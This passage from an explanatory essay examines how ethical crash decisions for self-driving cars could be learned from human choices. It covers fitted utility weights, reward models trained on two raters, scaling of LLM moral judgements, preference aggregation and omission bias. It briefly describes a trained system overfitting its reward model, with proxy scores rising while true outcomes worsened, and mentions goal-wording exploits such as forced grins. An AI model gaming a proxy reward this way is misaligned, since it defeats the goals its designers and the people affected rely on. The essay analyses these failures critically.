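Every action in those tasks caused either a severe injury or a death, so only the difference between the two weights, 1.15, is meaningful. The positive weight on a severe injury therefore doesn't mean participants wanted one.

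Comparing the columns directly is also risky, because all the weights in a model like this grow when people choose more consistently, so a larger weight need not mean stronger concern. Ratios within a column are safer to compare. In the severe-harm tasks, the victim's innocence counted about 1.6 times as much as the difference between a severe injury and a death. In the mild-harm tasks, it counted about 0.6 times as much as the difference between no injury and a minor one.

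### What the weights would make a car do

Suppose a car must either kill someone who caused the danger or severely injure someone who did not, and everything else is equal. The death scores −0.70, and the injury scores 0.46 − 1.90 = −1.44. The model predicts that 68% of people would choose the death, but a car that maximised this function would always choose it.

The weight on legality has a similar effect. Severely injuring someone while committing a severe traffic violation scores 0.46 − 1.87 = −1.41, so the car would choose a legal manoeuvre that kills someone over this one.

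The participants would probably not accept either result. All of them said that a car should always take physical harm into account, while only 15% said this about responsibility and 13% about legality. Their choices may reveal values they did not admit to. Another possible explanation is statistical, since many of the estimated weights were so strongly correlated that their separate effects could hardly be determined from the data.

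To deal with this, Gros and colleagues cut each model from more than 20 weights to about 14. When tested on answers not used for fitting, the smaller models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had therefore captured a real pattern, but the study used only 30 scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would predict choices in other kinds of crashes.

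A more serious gap is that no task offered a choice between severe and mild harm. The researchers expected people to avoid severe harm regardless of everything else, which would have hidden the other weights. Omitting this choice makes sense for studying the other features, but it is the choice a car most needs to get right. In the finished function, the car always takes the action in the milder harm group, and the weights apply only when both actions are in the same group. The researchers based this rule on people's choices in a pilot study and did not estimate it from the main experiment.

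The rule is a form of lexical priority and, like other such rules, it handles risk poorly. The function contains no probabilities, so it cannot compare a 1% chance of a severe injury with a certain minor injury to ten people. Somebody has to decide how likely severe harm must be before a situation counts as severe, and Gros and colleagues accept that there would be grey areas.

Adding probabilities to the formula would not be enough, because a fitted weight, like a Moral Machine score, does not show how much better people think one outcome is than another. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about transplants. If people would favour a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. Researchers would have to ask people about gambles to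 learn numbers that a planner can multiply by probabilities.

### Revising the weights

Gros and colleagues build on Augmented Utilitarianism, a framework for advanced AI systems that Aliman and Kester proposed in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019). Aliman and Kester were worried about machines that satisfy the wording of a goal but miss its point, such as one that paralyses our faces into permanent grins when told to make us smile. Classical utilitarianism scores only the outcome, while Augmented Utilitarianism also scores the agent and the action, and takes into account the state of mind of the people judging. A utility function built on it can therefore include blame and legality.

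The framework is meant to help a society work out what it should want a machine to do, given the society's chosen goals, rather than to prescribe what people ought to do. Aliman and Kester think this avoids the impossibility theorems that Eckersley relied on, because the ranking of two populations depends on who is ranking them. People in an enormous population with barely worthwhile lives might be horrified by a plan to replace them with a smaller, happier population. It is plausible that rankings differ in this way, but a single society that accepted all the principles in one of those theorems would still contradict itself.

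Since a society's values and knowledge change, the framework requires people to keep revising the function. Gros and colleagues describe a "Socio-Technological Feedback Loop" with four linked parts:

- *Governance* keeps the car's rules within legal and moral limits.
- *Design* turns people's preferences into rules for the car.
- *Development* builds the system and tests it.
- *Operation* manages the system in use and reports problems to the other three.

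The researchers' next step is to show people the car's simulated decisions, with the reasons for them, and ask whether they agree. If participants kept rejecting decisions that depended on blame, the researchers could change the weight given to blame, let it interact with other features, or add a feature they had missed. Showing the reasons is a good precaution, since people who see only a bad result tend to condemn a sound decision. Someone must still decide which complaints should change the function.

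### A reward model trained on two people

A weighted sum of six features may be too simple for moral judgement. A neural network could learn to compute the score instead, as it does when AI companies train chatbots on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer in a pair they will prefer. The chatbot then learns by trial and error to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

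Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this on crashes. Their software takes over when braking alone cannot prevent a collision, and it either stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. The reward model receives 40 numbers that describe the situation, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction, along with one of the actions. It returns a score, R. The probability that a person prefers A to B is:

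P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is another form of the formula from discrete choice modelling, with the network's score in place of the weighted sum. During training, the learned score made up 70% of the reward and fixed safety constraints made up the rest.

The researchers used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing. For each scenario, a written codebook determined which action would hit the fewest pedestrians. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied moral philosophy, compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethical.

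After training, the software's choices matched the casualty-minimising rule in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Always swerving left would have matched the rule in half of the full set of 200 scenarios, but the trained software never swerved left.

Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to the raters' values. They report that in about half the scenarios the software chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded, over minimising casualties. They also see signs of *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. They conclude that the software learned ethics as people practise it.

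The raters may well have favoured self-sacrifice, but the 42.5% is weak evidence that the software learned this from them. The codebook's rule counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians would usually have been following the rule. Omission bias cannot explain why the software would swerve right but never left. The software's behaviour may instead come from overfitting to noise in the human preferences. The researchers describe their training curves this way, because the reward model's scores levelled off while the true results kept getting worse.

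Agreement with the rule is also a flawed measure of how well the software learned. If the raters really disagreed with the rule, the choices of software that had learned their values perfectly would depart from it too. A fairer test would check the software's choices against comparisons that the same two raters made but that were not used in training.

In a second run, the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the software directly on the reward built into the simulated environment. Agreement with the rule peaked at 90.3%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42.5%, because it cannot be a share of the 40 test scenarios, where 36 correct answers would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%. The run does show that the software could learn to minimise casualties, and that the problem lay in the feedback or in how the reward model used it.

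Data from two raters can show that this kind of training is possible, but it shows very little about what people value. If one rater had an unusual preference for heroic drivers, it would affect a large part of the data. The researchers say that the preferences are those of this pair, and that they cannot separate individual quirks from general human tendencies.

### Language models and the human average

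Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing, so they may pick up moral preferences without anyone asking people about crashes. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website. The models' answers broadly matched people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising.

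Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, then tested whether larger models come closer to the human average. The study covered 75 versions of models, with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each version judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas that varied nine factors, such as age, sex and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto measured how much it changed the chance of being spared, and compared the model's score, *m*, with the human one, *h*:

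D = √( Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)² )

D is the straight-line distance between people's scores and a model's scores, with one dimension for each of the nine factors. With only two factors, if people scored 0.5 and 0.6 and a model scored 0.8 and 0.2, the differences would be 0.3 and 0.4, and D would be 0.5.

The distance from the human average shrank roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially among the smaller ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, although nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

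Some of this trend may have little to do with morals, because larger models might come closer to the human average partly by following the question better. A model that answered at random would score about zero on every factor, far from that average. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas can change when the options are called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Takemoto expects the trend to survive other wordings, but the exact exponent is not a law of moral development.

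Matching the human average exactly would be a doubtful goal for a car, because the model would then favour women and the young, which the German and European rules forbid. A designer could first forbid the model from using sex and age, then let it learn the rest from human choices. Goodall's fixed limits serve this purpose.

### People who disagree, with each other and with themselves

The human average also doesn't show how much people disagree. Gros and colleagues measured how far their participants agreed on the same scenarios, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.29 among participants of similar age and education. Researchers who use this scale usually want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

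To respect individual differences, Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights for each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, using 18 million of their choices. They then averaged the weights into one set, which a car could apply in a split second. In tests, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten.

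Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for a vote, but each visitor made only about 14 choices, which is too few for an accurate model of one person. When the researchers simulated voters, 30 choices each gave the right collective decision 84% of the time, and 100 choices each gave it 92%. Averaging weights also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their weights are larger.

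An average can also match nobody's view. Suppose each casualty counts as a loss of 100, half the public wants no extra penalty for steering into a bystander, and the other half wants a penalty of 1,000. The average penalty is 500, so the car swerves into one bystander to save seven people but not to save five. The first half of the public thinks it should swerve in both cases, and the second half thinks it should swerve in neither. The average may still be the fairest result available, but it is a political compromise and doesn't describe what either group values.

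*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead fits one model for each country and has the models vote on a series of decisions, under rules designed to give minorities influence in proportion to their size. If a quarter of voters would spare the old over the young, such rules could let them decide about a quarter of the cases. The old would then no longer be the ones who die every time, but cars would treat identical crashes differently, which gives up one of the main advantages of a shared rule.

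People also give different answers to the same moral question at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people, who changed their answers more often on harder cases.

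If choices about crashes are equally unstable, no model can predict them perfectly. Someone who departs from their usual answer 15% of the time is predictable at most 85% of the time. The 63.8% accuracy in the Dutch study is well below that, so most of the errors probably come from disagreement between people and from the simplicity of the model.

When people answer the same question differently at different times, it raises a moral problem as well as a technical one. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a machine should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average or neither. The later answer seems better if people changed their minds because they had thought about it, but worse if they were tired. Researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, and if they ask each question only once, they can't even tell that an answer would have changed.

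### Values or biases

A learning program has the same difficulty with biases. It fits whatever pattern is in the answers, whether or not people would defend it.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models for omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first question asks whether to tell the friend to do it, and the second asks whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer alive in the first case and dead in the second.

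All eight models showed the bias, in 6% to 55% of the pairs, and it was weaker in the larger models of each family. The researchers had selected scenarios likely to provoke it, so the rates would be lower for moral questions in general. They cite a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues in which language models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. If that is right, training can exaggerate a human bias as well as copy it. Prompting the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, though some models then shifted towards acting in both versions.

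For cars, it is less clear that this pattern is always a mistake. Suppose a car is heading for one pedestrian and could swerve into another. Someone who says it should stay on course, and says the same when the two pedestrians trade places, would fail the test. But that person may believe, as many deontologists do, that a car must not steer into people who were not in danger. The answers are the same whether they come from a bias or a principle, so somebody has to decide whether the car should learn them.

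Aliman and Kester suggest letting people experience possible outcomes in virtual reality before judging them. This could help people who misjudge what an outcome would be like, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement about whether killing is worse than letting die.

### Explaining a learned choice

A weighted sum is easier to check for flaws than a neural network. Anyone with the table of weights can use subtraction to find that the Dutch function ranks an innocent person's injury below a guilty person's death, and can object before a car uses it. A neural network has no such table, so someone would have to think of that case and test it to find the same flaw.

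Goodall's third phase was meant to solve this with *rule extraction*, a set of techniques for turning a network's internal workings into rules that people can read. He warned that the rules do not accurately represent every decision, and that some are too complicated to help. A car's explanation of a crash could therefore be only an approximation, when investigators need to know what the network actually did.

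A learned utility function is also fixed before the crash. Noothigattu and colleagues combine their voters' weights in advance because a car has no time to consult a million people. Several participants in the Dutch study thought that blame should count for less when the victim is a child, which a sum of separate weights cannot express. A later round of the feedback loop could add a term for this, but until then the car would count blame as heavily against a child who ran into the road as against an adult.
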